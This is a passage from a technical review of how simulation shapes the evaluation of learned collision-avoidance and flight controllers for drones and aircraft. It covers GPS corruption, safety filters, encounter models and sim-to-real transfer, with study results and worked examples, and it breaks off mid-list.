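*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to separate delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. Like Aziz and Wei's policy, it controls only speed and acts once a second. It uses broadcasts from up to five other drones within 500 metres. Here, an NMAC means that two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

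At each step, the simulator has a probability *R* of replacing the drone's entire observation with a harmful one. This can shift positions by up to 60 metres along each axis, speeds by up to 2 m/s and headings by up to 5 degrees. Two drones can shift in opposite directions, so the apparent distance between them can be wrong by up to 170 metres. When *R* = 0.35, the drone has a 35% chance each second of receiving a corrupted observation, and otherwise receives a perfect one.

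The simulator chooses the harmful observation with a value network, which estimates future reward from the current situation:

$$\tilde S=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

*S* is the true situation, κ is the set of maximum errors, and ∇*V* is the rate at which the estimated reward changes with each number in the observation. The formula shifts each number by its maximum error in the direction that lowers the estimate.

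The researchers first trained a "nominal" policy on correct data, then continued training a copy with *R* between 0 and 0.5. They penalised the copy for responding differently to correct and corrupted observations, and for departing from the nominal policy when the data were correct. Without the second penalty, training became unstable and there were many NMACs even with correct data.

They tested both policies over 100 episodes:

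| Corruption level | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| *R* = 0 | about equal to robust | about equal to nominal |
| Highest *R* with near-zero NMACs | about 0.25 | about 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at *R* = 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

Tests in a simulator without position errors would have shown no reason to prefer the robust policy. The results support ranking it above the nominal policy when position data are corrupted in this way. They do not show that training with worst-case errors works better than training with random noise, because the researchers did not test a policy trained with noise.

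The results also do not show that the robust policy can tolerate spoofing for 35% of a flight. At *R* = 0.35, a run of corrupted observations lasts about 1.5 seconds on average, and then the policy receives a perfect observation and can correct its speed. But in a drag-off attack, the spoofer matches the real satellite signal, then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one, and the drone may receive no correct positions for minutes. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also leave out lost and delayed messages.

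They prove a limit on how much expected reward the corruption can cost:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

*Q*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible absolute value of the expected total reward, and *B* limits how much the policy's action probabilities differ between correct and corrupted data. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 0.35, the fraction is about 35. The loss can never exceed 2*Q*<sub>max</sub>, so the bound is useful only if *B* is below about 0.0017. The bound applies to reward, not directly to NMACs.

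### Filtering the data during flight

Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that runs during flight. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two such filters on a policy trained with correct data, using similar routes and the same 100-metre NMAC distance.

In this study, *R* sets the size of the error and not its probability:

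$$o=(1-R)\,s+R\,\xi$$

The policy receives *o*, a blend of the true situation *s* and a harmful observation ξ. The harmful observation can differ from the true situation by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, but its headings are always correct. At *R* = 0.5, the positions the policy receives can be wrong by 30 metres along each axis at every step.

Both filters use an assumed maximum error level, *R*<sub>max</sub>, to calculate a pessimistic version of the traffic. At *R*<sub>max</sub> = 0.7, they shift the reported position of each drone in a pair 42 metres towards the other along each axis and increase the reported closing speed. The observation filter gives this version to the policy, which chooses a command as usual.

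The action filter leaves the policy's input alone but checks its command with a hand-written safety score:

$$h=\lVert r\rVert^2-D^2+\alpha\,r\cdot v$$

where *r* is the drones' relative position, *v* is their relative velocity, *D* is 100 metres and α sets how much their closing speed counts. If a command would reduce a positive score by more than 20% in the next second, the filter substitutes the closest acceptable command.

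The action filter had almost no effect on near mid-air collisions, and with the highest α it made the policy less safe. Zongo and Wei suggest that its one-second check disrupts the policy's longer learned sequences of speed changes. They note that only the action filter can offer a mathematical guarantee, which could matter for certification. The guarantee holds only if the assumed error is large enough and the other drone behaves as predicted.

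The observation filter worked much better. The table shows NMACs in 100 episodes, with *R*<sub>max</sub> = 0.7.

| Actual error level *R* | Without filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 31 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 23 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 67 | 8 |

With correct positions, the policy did better without the filter, though with counts of only 2 and 8, the difference could be due to chance. At every other level in the table, the filtered policy was clearly safer. A developer who tested only with correct positions would have had no reason to add the filter.

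If the assumed error is much too small, the filter has little effect. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 0.1, it moved each drone by only 6 metres along each axis, and NMACs stayed high once *R* reached 0.25. A moderate underestimate did less harm. At *R* = 1, the filter allowed for 42 metres of error along each axis when the actual error could reach 60, but NMACs fell from 67 to 8.

Assuming too large an error can also be dangerous. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1, the filtered policy had more NMACs than the unfiltered one when positions were correct. Zongo and Wei attribute this to false alarms. Another possible cause is that their formula moves the two drones a total of 120 metres towards each other along each axis. A drone 100 metres ahead would appear 20 metres behind, unless the software stops the shift when their positions meet.

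They suggest an *R*<sub>max</sub> of 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. A fixed value may be too small during an attack, since a spoofer does not have to stay within 60 metres. Raising it in time would require detecting the attack. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the FAA had no defined real-time system for detecting all such threats. False headings could also defeat the filter, for example by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. The filter may also slow traffic, but the researchers did not measure this.

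### Similar corruption, very different NMAC counts

Absolute risk differs greatly between the two drone studies. In the training study, the nominal policy has about 18 NMACs per episode when 95% of observations are fully corrupted (*R* = 0.95). In the filter study, a similar policy has only 0.67 per episode when all observations are fully corrupted (*R* = 1) with the same 60-metre limit.

Traffic levels may differ between the studies, and only the training study corrupts headings. The position errors probably act in opposite directions. Zongo and colleagues choose the observation with the lowest estimated reward, which should usually make other drones look closer than they are and cause false alarms. Zongo and Wei make other drones look further away, which hides real danger. Neither count reliably estimates the NMAC rate over a real city, where errors would have their own sizes, directions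 and timing.

The filter moves drones closer together in the data, which corrects an error that makes them look too far apart but would worsen one that already makes them look too close. Its 90% average reduction in NMACs may therefore not carry over to the corruption used in the training study.

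## How much depends on the simulated traffic and aircraft performance?

A simulator can model delay, wind and position errors perfectly and still rank controllers incorrectly, because simulated safety is an average over the encounters the simulator generates. An unrealistic mix of encounters can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of crossing and overtaking aircraft. The mix also changes each system's risk ratio.

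### Finding the mix at which the order flips

The invented figures below compare two collision avoidance systems, A and B, against intruders that fly straight and intruders that turn or change their rate of climb in the last minute. The figures are NMACs per 100,000 encounters of each kind.

| Intruder | No system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Manoeuvres | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |

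If a fraction *m* of intruders manoeuvre, A and B have equally many NMACs when

$$10(1-m)+400m=30(1-m)+200m$$

which gives *m* = 1/11, or about 9%. A is safer below that and B above it.

| Share of intruders that manoeuvre | Risk ratio, A | Risk ratio, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The order flips at a small share because manoeuvring intruders cause five times as many NMACs without a system, so even a few of them have a large effect on the overall result. A's risk ratio also doubles between the two rows, although A has not changed. If developers report results separately for each kind of encounter, others can recalculate the order for their own airspace.

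### How an encounter model is fitted to radar data

Developers draw a realistic mix of simulated encounters between aircraft from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of recorded traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for the FAA. It covers pairs of aircraft with transponders, at least one of them normally in contact with air traffic control. The model is called "correlated" because a controller has probably already intervened, which links the two flight paths. The laboratory also built uncorrelated models, which draw each path independently, for aircraft that meet without a controller's help.

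Kochenderfer and colleagues started with nine months of data from more than 120 radars. A coarse filter found about 5.2 million possible encounters. They removed poor-quality tracks, formation flights, parallel approaches and other cases outside the model's scope, which left 411,867 encounters.

They then fitted two Bayesian networks, sets of linked probability tables. The first describes the overall situation, including altitude, airspeeds, approach angle and miss distance. Each table depends on a few of the others. For example, an encounter between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground has an 11% chance of being in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest US airports. The second network updates each aircraft's turn rate and vertical rate every second. Earlier models allowed at most one change of vertical rate per encounter, which made intruders easier to predict.

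Finally, the simulator positions the two aircraft so that they will reach the chosen miss distance if neither takes avoiding action. It starts the encounter about 40 seconds before the closest approach and runs it with and without the collision avoidance system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the resulting risk ratio as

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{NMAC with the system})}{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

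where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight that the encounter model gives to encounter *i*. Each *P<sub>i</sub>* is a probability because altimeter errors can decide whether a close pass counts as an NMAC. The weights allow developers to simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correct for it.

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model on features they had not built into it. Aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. They closed slowly in 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the simulated ones. The researchers considered this realistic, and for most purposes it is. But TCAS is known to be less effective when aircraft close slowly, and the model produces about 65% too many of these encounters, more than chance would explain. The excess could affect a close comparison between two systems that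 handle slow closures differently.

The choice of model can matter more than these errors. In a safety study of TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that its US encounter model gave lower risk ratios than the latest European one, which made TCAS look more effective, but higher overall NMAC rates, which made the airspace look more dangerous. A system that ranks first in every model tested is therefore a safer choice than one that ranks first in only one. SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, used several encounter models to assess ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS.

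### What past traffic cannot show

An encounter model describes the aircraft and procedures that were in use when the radars recorded them. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their data include few, if any, unmanned aircraft, which may turn and climb at different rates. They expect the model to remain suitable if air traffic control treats unmanned aircraft exactly like others, but to need adjustment otherwise. Katz and colleagues note that developers must rely on expert judgement for new types of aircraft with too little data.

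Developers can replace one of the two aircraft and keep the other from the data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also used radar tracks from 14 single-runway airports to build an airport-approach model in which an unmanned aircraft flies straight in to land. This substitution is reasonable if other pilots treat the unmanned aircraft as they would any other. If they give it more room, the model will contain too many close encounters.

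The recorded encounters are mostly ones that human controllers did not prevent. A learned controller might prevent many of these but allow others, such as several aircraft converging at once. The Lincoln model contains only pairs of aircraft, so it could not represent that case.

Starting every test run with a conflict can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues compared learned policies with MVP, the repulsion-based method, for drones climbing or descending through layers of cruising traffic. When both could change speed and heading, 0.33% of the learned policy's conflicts ended in a loss of separation, against 0.15% of MVP's. Yet the learned policy had fewer losses overall, which implies that it had less than half as many conflicts. It often manoeuvred before a conflict arose,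 and a test that began every run with a conflict would have missed this benefit and ranked MVP first.

### Pilots who ignore or reverse an advisory

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude receive opposite advisories, one to climb and one to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute, and have 20 seconds to carry them out. If both pilots comply, the aircraft end up 1,000 feet apart vertically. If one ignores the advisory, they end up 500 feet apart. If one goes the wrong way, they remain at the same altitude as each other.

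Katz and colleagues describe the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. SESAR's tests of ACAS Xa included an encounter model specialised for this kind of geometry.

Less dramatic departures are common. SESAR's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found that pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS expects, which reduces its safety benefit. (An RA, or resolution advisory, is the instruction to climb or descend.) MIT Lincoln Laboratory's TCAS study gives an idea of the cost. With version 7.1 on both aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.016 if both pilots responded and 0.096 if one did not. If one pilot failed to respond in a fifth of otherwise similar encounters, the overall ratio would be

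$$0.8\times0.016+0.2\times0.096=0.032$$

or twice the figure for perfect compliance.

Non-compliance can also change which of two collision avoidance systems ranks as safer. TCAS uses fixed projections, while the model behind ACAS X includes random intruder accelerations and random pilot delays. A simulator in which pilots respond with perfect regularity and intruders fly straight matches TCAS's assumptions, so it probably overstates TCAS's safety relative to ACAS X.

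### When the other aircraft have controllers too

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each over a suburb of Dallas. The drones flew routes that merged and crossed, and they could change only their speed. Each company used either a learned policy or a hand-written rule. The table shows the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode across both fleets when all the drones were identical. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as an NMAC.

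| Other company's controller | Company uses learned policy | Company uses rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Rule | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The safer controller for a company, whether the rule or the learned policy, is the one the other company isn't using. A simulator that gives all the traffic the same controller would produce only the 0.30 and 0.53 results. These favour the learned policy, even though the rule is safer for a company when the other already uses a learned policy.

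Sharifi and colleagues retrained the learned policies for each pairing, so the table does not show how a policy performs with a fleet it has never trained with. It would probably perform worse.

The drones' performance also mattered. When one company's drones had a lower top speed, weaker acceleration and a shorter sensing range, NMACs rose from 0.53 to 0.77 if both fleets used the rule, but fell from 0.30 to 0.22 if both used learned policies. The learned policies' advantage therefore more than doubled. All three characteristics changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

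### Training in heavier traffic than the controller will meet

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, used BlueSky to test the effect of traffic density. They compared a rule-based method derived from MVP with policies trained at the same density as the test. As in the earlier study of cruising layers, about 5% of the drones climbed or descended through the others and had to stay 50 metres away from them horizontally.

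| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres, rule-based | Losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres, learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

The rule-based method is clearly safer in light traffic, and the learned policy clearly is at the highest density. Between those densities, the safer method changes more than once. The learned policy in each row was trained separately, so luck in training may explain why the rule-based method is safer again at 200.

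In a second experiment, they trained policies at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 and tested each across the whole range. The policy trained at 25 did badly in heavy traffic. It had learned to slow its climb or descent when other drones were near, which works only if the layers are fairly empty. The policy trained at 2,000 had fewer losses of separation than the rule-based method at every density above about 50, and roughly as many below that. It also generally did better than policies trained at the test density.

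A density of 2,000 means about 16,500 drones within 3 kilometres of a point, which nobody expects to see. Training at that density helped because conflicts are rare in light traffic, so a policy trained there has few chances to learn from them. Training traffic can therefore be unrealistic, but the traffic in the final test has to resemble what the controller will meet. The benefit has a limit, since the policy trained at 2,000 had more severe losses of separation at densities of 25 and 50 than at higher ones.

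These results apply to passive traffic, in which the cruising drones all flew at the same speed and never gave way. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, whose study used the same arrangement, compare it to merging onto a motorway where no other driver makes room. If the cruising drones also manoeuvred, they would be harder to predict, and the order might change again.

### Generating whole traffic scenes

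An encounter model produces two aircraft at a time, and a scripted simulator can't easily reproduce how air traffic controllers steer many at once. In *DiTSG*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on 991,665 overlapping two-minute scenes cut from a year of recorded arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea. The user specifies the number of aircraft and when each should land. The model starts with random positions for all the aircraft and refines them together in 50 steps, so that each path depends on the others.

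About 0.10% of the generated scenes contained a loss of separation, defined here as two aircraft being within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The rate was 0.25% for a comparison model that started each aircraft from an independent random draw, and zero for the real scenes used in testing. A new scene starts every six seconds, so those real scenes cover only about 165 hours of traffic, which is too little to measure a very rare event.

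A rate of 0.10% is low enough for studying workload or training air traffic controllers, two of the uses Yoon and colleagues propose, but it is high for measuring safety. A million generated scenes would include about 1,000 with a loss of separation. Many of these would probably be generator errors, which could easily outnumber the failures of the learned controller under test.

The generated aircraft also follow fixed paths, so if a learned controller slows one, those behind it do not respond. The paths already reflect human controllers' instructions, so much of the separation is already done. The scenes are more useful as starting positions for a simulator that then moves the aircraft itself. Yoon and colleagues plan to generate longer flights and add explicit separation constraints. These would remove false conflicts, but they could also remove the rare real ones that a safety test needs.

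### Why identical climbs let a policy memorise

Even with realistic traffic, a simulator can make each aircraft too predictable. Many simulators use BADA (Base of Aircraft Data), a performance model from EUROCONTROL. It calculates climbs and descents from equations for each aircraft type, so the same type starting in the same conditions always follows the same profile. Real climbs vary with weight, engine settings and the airline's procedures, much of which air traffic control does not know.

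For example, an airliner is climbing from 25,000 feet and will cross the path of another at 31,000 feet in four minutes. In the simulator it always climbs at 1,800 feet per minute, so it crosses at 32,200 feet, 1,200 feet above the other aircraft. A policy trained on thousands of these climbs can learn to let it continue. In reality, a climb 10% slower would leave only 480 feet between them, and even one 3% slower would break the 1,000-foot separation minimum. A more cautious policy would hold the aircraft at 30,000 feet until the other had passed. Both policies always keep the minimum separation in the simulator, but the cautious one causes more delay, so the riskier one looks better.

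Solving this requires varying the climb itself, because if only the starting positions are randomised, the policy can still learn the fixed relationship between the start of a climb and the rest of it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) warns that policies trained on deterministic trajectories may generalise poorly to real traffic. Its simulator draws each trajectory from a probabilistic model trained on past flights, and uses BADA's energy equations to keep the results physically plausible. With that variation, the riskier policy would sometimes lose separation in training and be penalised for it.

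## What has happened when controllers trained in simulation were flown?

In flight, all of a simulator's omissions affect the controller at once. Most of the learned controllers in this section flew on real aircraft without further training, but some flew noticeably worse than they had in simulation. The causes were often mundane, such as an autopilot setting or a clock that kept running. Few research teams flew or recorded enough to measure the gap between simulation and flight.

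### A path error that more than doubled

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) report one of the few direct measurements of that gap. They trained a policy to help an octorotor, a drone with eight rotors, keep to its path in wind. A conventional controller calculates the velocity needed to reach the next waypoint, and every half second the policy adds a correction of up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis.

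Coursey and colleagues trained a policy in an open-source multirotor simulator, on a model of a 10.7-kilogram drone. They then used it to fly a similar drone five times, four times on a short route and once on a longer one. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift at a constant altitude, and repeated both routes in the simulator with that wind plus turbulence.

| Measure | Short route, simulated | Short route, real | Long route, simulated | Long route, real |
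|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from path | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
| Largest distance from path | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time more than 2 m from path | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Time more than 5 m from path | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average deviation from the path was about 2.4 times as large in real flight as in simulation. Whether that is safe depends on the width of the corridor. The policy was trained with a corridor extending 2 metres from the path, and the real drone was outside it 16 to 21% of the time. Coursey and colleagues suggest that 5 metres may be acceptable in practice. The drone stayed within that limit, but on the long route it came within about a centimetre of it.

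The biggest difference between the simulated and real flight data was the direction the drone faced. In the simulator it always faced north, while the real autopilot turned it towards each waypoint. Coursey and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce simulated measurements, and its errors on the real data were largest when the drone flew south.

This finding shows where the simulator and the aircraft differed, but not why the path error grew. The drone did not stray much further from its path when flying south. The real autopilot also used different control software from the simulator, and the wind estimate was rough. Coursey and colleagues report no flights without the learned corrections, so the results do not show whether they helped.

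### What the first fixed-wing flights revealed

In 2021, researchers in Norway flew a learned controller on a Skywalker X8, a 3.8-kilogram flying wing. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) describes two days of flights, one in light wind and one in wind averaging 12.5 m/s. The controller moved the control surfaces directly to reach the roll and pitch angles that a pilot or autopilot requested.

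In earlier trials, the aircraft had oscillated so much that the researchers had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it airborne. The simulator had not shown this oscillation, and they first suspected that it overestimated the natural damping of the aircraft's pitching motion. Cutting the simulated damping to a tenth of its original value helped only a little.

Bøhn and colleagues then reproduced the oscillation in simulation by training a policy with a 10-millisecond delay, their estimate for the real aircraft, and testing it with a longer one. Training with a 100-millisecond delay almost eliminated the oscillation in flight. They believe this is far longer than the real delay, so a less accurate value produced a better controller.

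The aircraft also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. The simulator had exaggerated the twisting force from the propeller, so the policy had learned to counteract a force that was mostly absent in real flight. With a new policy trained without this force, the aircraft rolled more evenly in a brief flight test.

The aircraft also settled at a roll or pitch angle slightly off the requested one, a consistent error that did not occur in the simulator. Bøhn and colleagues tried several changes to the training, but none eliminated it. They could compensate by measuring the error and shifting the requested angle.

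This error was the main difference in flight between the learned controller and ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot that otherwise performed about equally well. A comparison in the simulator would not have shown it. The flight comparison was not perfectly matched, because the aircraft was damaged after the ArduPlane runs and flew the learned controller's runs with a new wing and duct tape.

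### System identification, step by step

One response to such faults is to make the simulator match the aircraft better through system identification, which means estimating a model's parameters from measurements of the real system. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, did this for a 2.9-kilogram aeroplane trained to intercept other drones.

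The part of their model that describes pitching is

$$C_m=C_{m0}+C_{m\alpha}\,\alpha+C_{mq}\,\frac{qc}{2V}+C_{m\delta}\,\delta$$

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is the pitching moment, scaled for airspeed and wing size. The angle of attack α is the angle at which the air meets the wing, *q* is the pitch rate, *c* is the average width of the wing from front to back, *V* is the airspeed and δ is the elevator position. The four coefficients on the right are the unknowns. Finding them took five steps:

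1. Weigh and measure the aircraft, and estimate how strongly it resists rotation. Van Hamersveld and colleagues treated the fuselage as a box and the wing as a flat plate.
2. Fly it while moving the controls, and record its motion, control positions and angle of attack.
3. Calculate the pitching moment at each instant from the recorded motion.
4. Find the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the measured and modelled moments.
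5. Test the fitted model on a different flight.

They made three flights. In the first, they relied on the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack and mostly left its stabilisation on. In the other two, they measured the angle with a small wind vane and moved each control separately.

| Quantity | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Value used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of angle of attack on pitching moment (*C<sub>mα</sub>*) | −0.051 | −0.189 | −0.172 | −0.18 |
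| Effect of angle of attack on lift | 1.34 | 3.11 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Fit for pitching moment (*R*²; 1 is perfect) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.69 | – |

The vane mattered more than any later refinement could have. If van Hamersveld and colleagues had varied the first flight's values by 30% in training, the range would still have excluded the values from the other two flights.

Even the better flights gave a rough model that explained only about a quarter of the variation in rolling moment. Van Hamersveld and colleagues considered it good enough because they planned to vary the parameters in training. More careful measurement does not guarantee a close match. Bøhn and colleagues started with wind-tunnel data and computer simulations of the airflow, but a 15-second test with rapid control movements still showed large errors, especially in the pitching moment.

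### Domain randomisation in a wind tunnel

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many simulated versions of the aircraft, so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of estimates. In *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022) compared this method with more detailed modelling. As in their wind-tunnel tests of delay, they mounted half an aeroplane on a shaft so that it could only pitch.

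They began with a linear model of the same form as the equation above. At the start of each 30-second training episode, the simulator multiplied *C<sub>mα</sub>*, *C<sub>mq</sub>* and *C<sub>mδ</sub>* by separate random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and shifted *C<sub>m0</sub>* by up to 0.015 in either direction. One policy then trained on all these versions. If *p* stands for the random parameters and *P* for the distribution they come from, training seeks the policy with the highest average reward over that distribution:

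$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\big[J(\pi;p)\big]$$

The policy did not receive the random values, but its memory layer let it infer how the aeroplane was behaving from the aeroplane's recent responses.

Wada and colleagues also trained two kinds of controller with fixed coefficients. One used the linear model, and the other used a more accurate model that included shaft friction. All three kinds trained with the same sensor noise, delays of at least 100 milliseconds and wind speeds from 8 to 22 m/s. All followed the target angles well in simulation.

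Wada and colleagues then ran the controllers in the tunnel at six wind speeds, three times at each. They repeated the tests after adding masses to the shaft, doubling the elevator's area, or deflecting an aileron by 40 degrees.

| Aeroplane | Linear model | Model with friction | Randomised linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Wrong angle at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 m/s | Followed target | Followed target, with more lag |
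| Added masses | Wrong angle, and oscillation at 20 m/s | Good at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 m/s | Followed target |
| Larger elevator | Wrong angle, and oscillation at 20 m/s | Good at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 m/s | Followed target |
| Deflected aileron | Wrong angle | Wrong angle | Followed target after a quick correction |

The more accurate model arguably produced the best controller for the unmodified aeroplane, because the randomised controller responded later. The randomised controller was clearly better after each modification, even though its simulator had no friction.

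The elevator movements help explain why. At 10 m/s, the controller from the linear model moved the elevator in almost the same way on all four versions of the aeroplane, even when the pitch angle was wrong. It had learned which elevator position produced each angle in the simulator. The randomised controller could not rely on a fixed relationship, so it had to respond to the pitch error. With the aileron deflected, for example, holding the nose 5 degrees up required about 33 degrees of elevator instead of 24, and only the randomised controller made roughly the right correction.

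The controller trained with friction oscillated, but its average error over the tests was only slightly larger than the randomised controller's, so average error alone would have hidden much of the difference between them.

### What the comparison says about accuracy

An accurate simulator matches the aircraft as it was when measured, but repairs, wear or a different payload can change the aircraft afterwards. If a controller has to tolerate such changes, matching one version of the aircraft is not enough. Accuracy still matters because randomising the simulator's parameters helps only if the ranges include something close to the real aircraft.

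The experiment does not show that simple models are better than detailed ones. Wada and colleagues did not train a controller with both friction and randomisation, which might have outperformed the others. They also tested only pitching, in a steady wind.

The modifications were also milder than they look. Adding the masses raised the estimated *C<sub>mα</sub>* by 49%, which is outside the training range, but it also raised the estimated resistance to rotation by 32%. The aeroplane's angular acceleration depends on the ratio of the two, which rose by only 13%. The larger elevator raised *C<sub>mδ</sub>* by 41%, just above the 40% limit. The results are therefore weak evidence that randomisation protects a controller far outside its training range.

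### The cost of randomising too widely

A policy that has to work on every version of an aircraft may become too cautious on the real one. Suppose a simple controller moves the elevator in proportion to the pitch error, and the aeroplane oscillates if its response is too strong. If the elevator's effectiveness can vary by a fraction *w* in either direction, the controller has to be gentle enough for the most effective elevator. Compared with a controller tuned for each elevator individually, its relative strength of response is then

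$$\frac{1}{1+w}\ \text{on the average elevator},\qquad \frac{1-w}{1+w}\ \text{on the weakest}$$

These are 83% and 67% with *w* = 0.2, 71% and 43% with *w* = 0.4 (the range in the wind-tunnel study), and 56% and 11% with *w* = 0.8. A policy with memory can reduce this loss by inferring which elevator it has. Even so, Wada and colleagues' randomised controller had more lag, and they suggest that randomisation may have made it conservative.

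Researchers therefore choose different ranges for different quantities. Bøhn and colleagues based each range on how uncertain they were about that parameter, and used wider ranges for estimates that came only from airflow simulations. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a quadrotor to fly through gates, sometimes upside down. The table compares their ranges with two others.

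| Aircraft | What varied in training | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel aeroplane | Effects of angle, pitch rate and elevator | ±40% |
| Aerobatic quadrotor | Air drag | ±50% |
| Aerobatic quadrotor | Response to thrust and rotation commands | ±20% |
| Aerobatic quadrotor | Extra delay, on top of smoothing over 80 ms | 4 to 36 ms |
| Fixed-wing interceptor | Aircraft parameters | ±1% at first, planned to reach ±30% |

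Van Hamersveld and colleagues widened the randomisation range in stages as their policy improved, but the policy never passed the penultimate stage, ±25%. They took the 30% figure from earlier work, and note that such wide randomisation reduces performance and may not be necessary.

Like Wang and Zhao's variable-pitch aircraft, Han and colleagues' quadrotor flew without further training. It repeatedly passed through four fixed gates, and through one moving sideways at about 1 m/s. In 50 simulated flights with gates moving at that speed, the policy always succeeded. Han and colleagues give no count of real attempts or failures, so the gap between simulated and real success rates is unknown. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone and the gates precisely, which avoided most of the position errors the drone would face outdoors.

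### Training against the worst model errors

Random draws rarely produce the combination of errors that would be hardest for a policy to handle, so adversarial training searches for it. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained two policies against each other. The first flew a simulated 4.9-kilogram aeroplane along a curved path, while the second, the adversary, changed the aircraft's six force and moment coefficients during the flight. The adversary's reward was the negative of the first policy's. Limits on how much and how quickly the coefficients could change were based on flight data.

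In each iteration, the pilot policy trained while the adversary stayed fixed, and then the roles reversed. For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained other policies with random changes within the same limits. They trained four policies of each type and tested each in 1,000 simulated flights against an adversary that had trained against a different, conventional controller.

| Training | Average path error | Largest path error, averaged over flights |
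|---|---|---|
| Random changes, 100 iterations | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes, 500 iterations | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary, 100 iterations | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary, 500 iterations | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

The adversarial policies performed worst after short training, probably because they had not yet learned to fly well, but best after longer training. Their advantage was clearest in the largest errors, where the worst of the four adversarial policies did better than the best of the eight randomly trained ones.

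However, the comparison favours adversarial training because every flight in it included an adversary, and real model errors are not chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses. Marquis and colleagues leave flight tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the advantage carries over to a real aeroplane.

### A clock that ran past its training range

Van Hamersveld and colleagues' flights show how much can go wrong for reasons other than inaccurate simulated physics. Their policy received a camera-based estimate of the target's position and directly controlled the throttle and control surfaces. An earlier version also received the time since the start of the engagement.

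One of the policy's inputs was how long it had been running. In training, this time could never exceed the length of an episode, which was 20 to 45 seconds in the published schedule. In flight, the software ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off. If the person first switched it on after five minutes, the policy would receive a value of 300 seconds. The aircraft behaved unpredictably in flight.

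Randomising the aircraft's mass or drag would not have prevented this, because the simulator would still have started the clock at zero in every episode. The researchers removed the input, which had not helped the policy anyway. Restarting the clock each time the policy took control should also have kept the value within range.

Other mismatches came from the surrounding system:

- In early flights, the policy received flight data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. The researchers describe matching these rates as a key insight.
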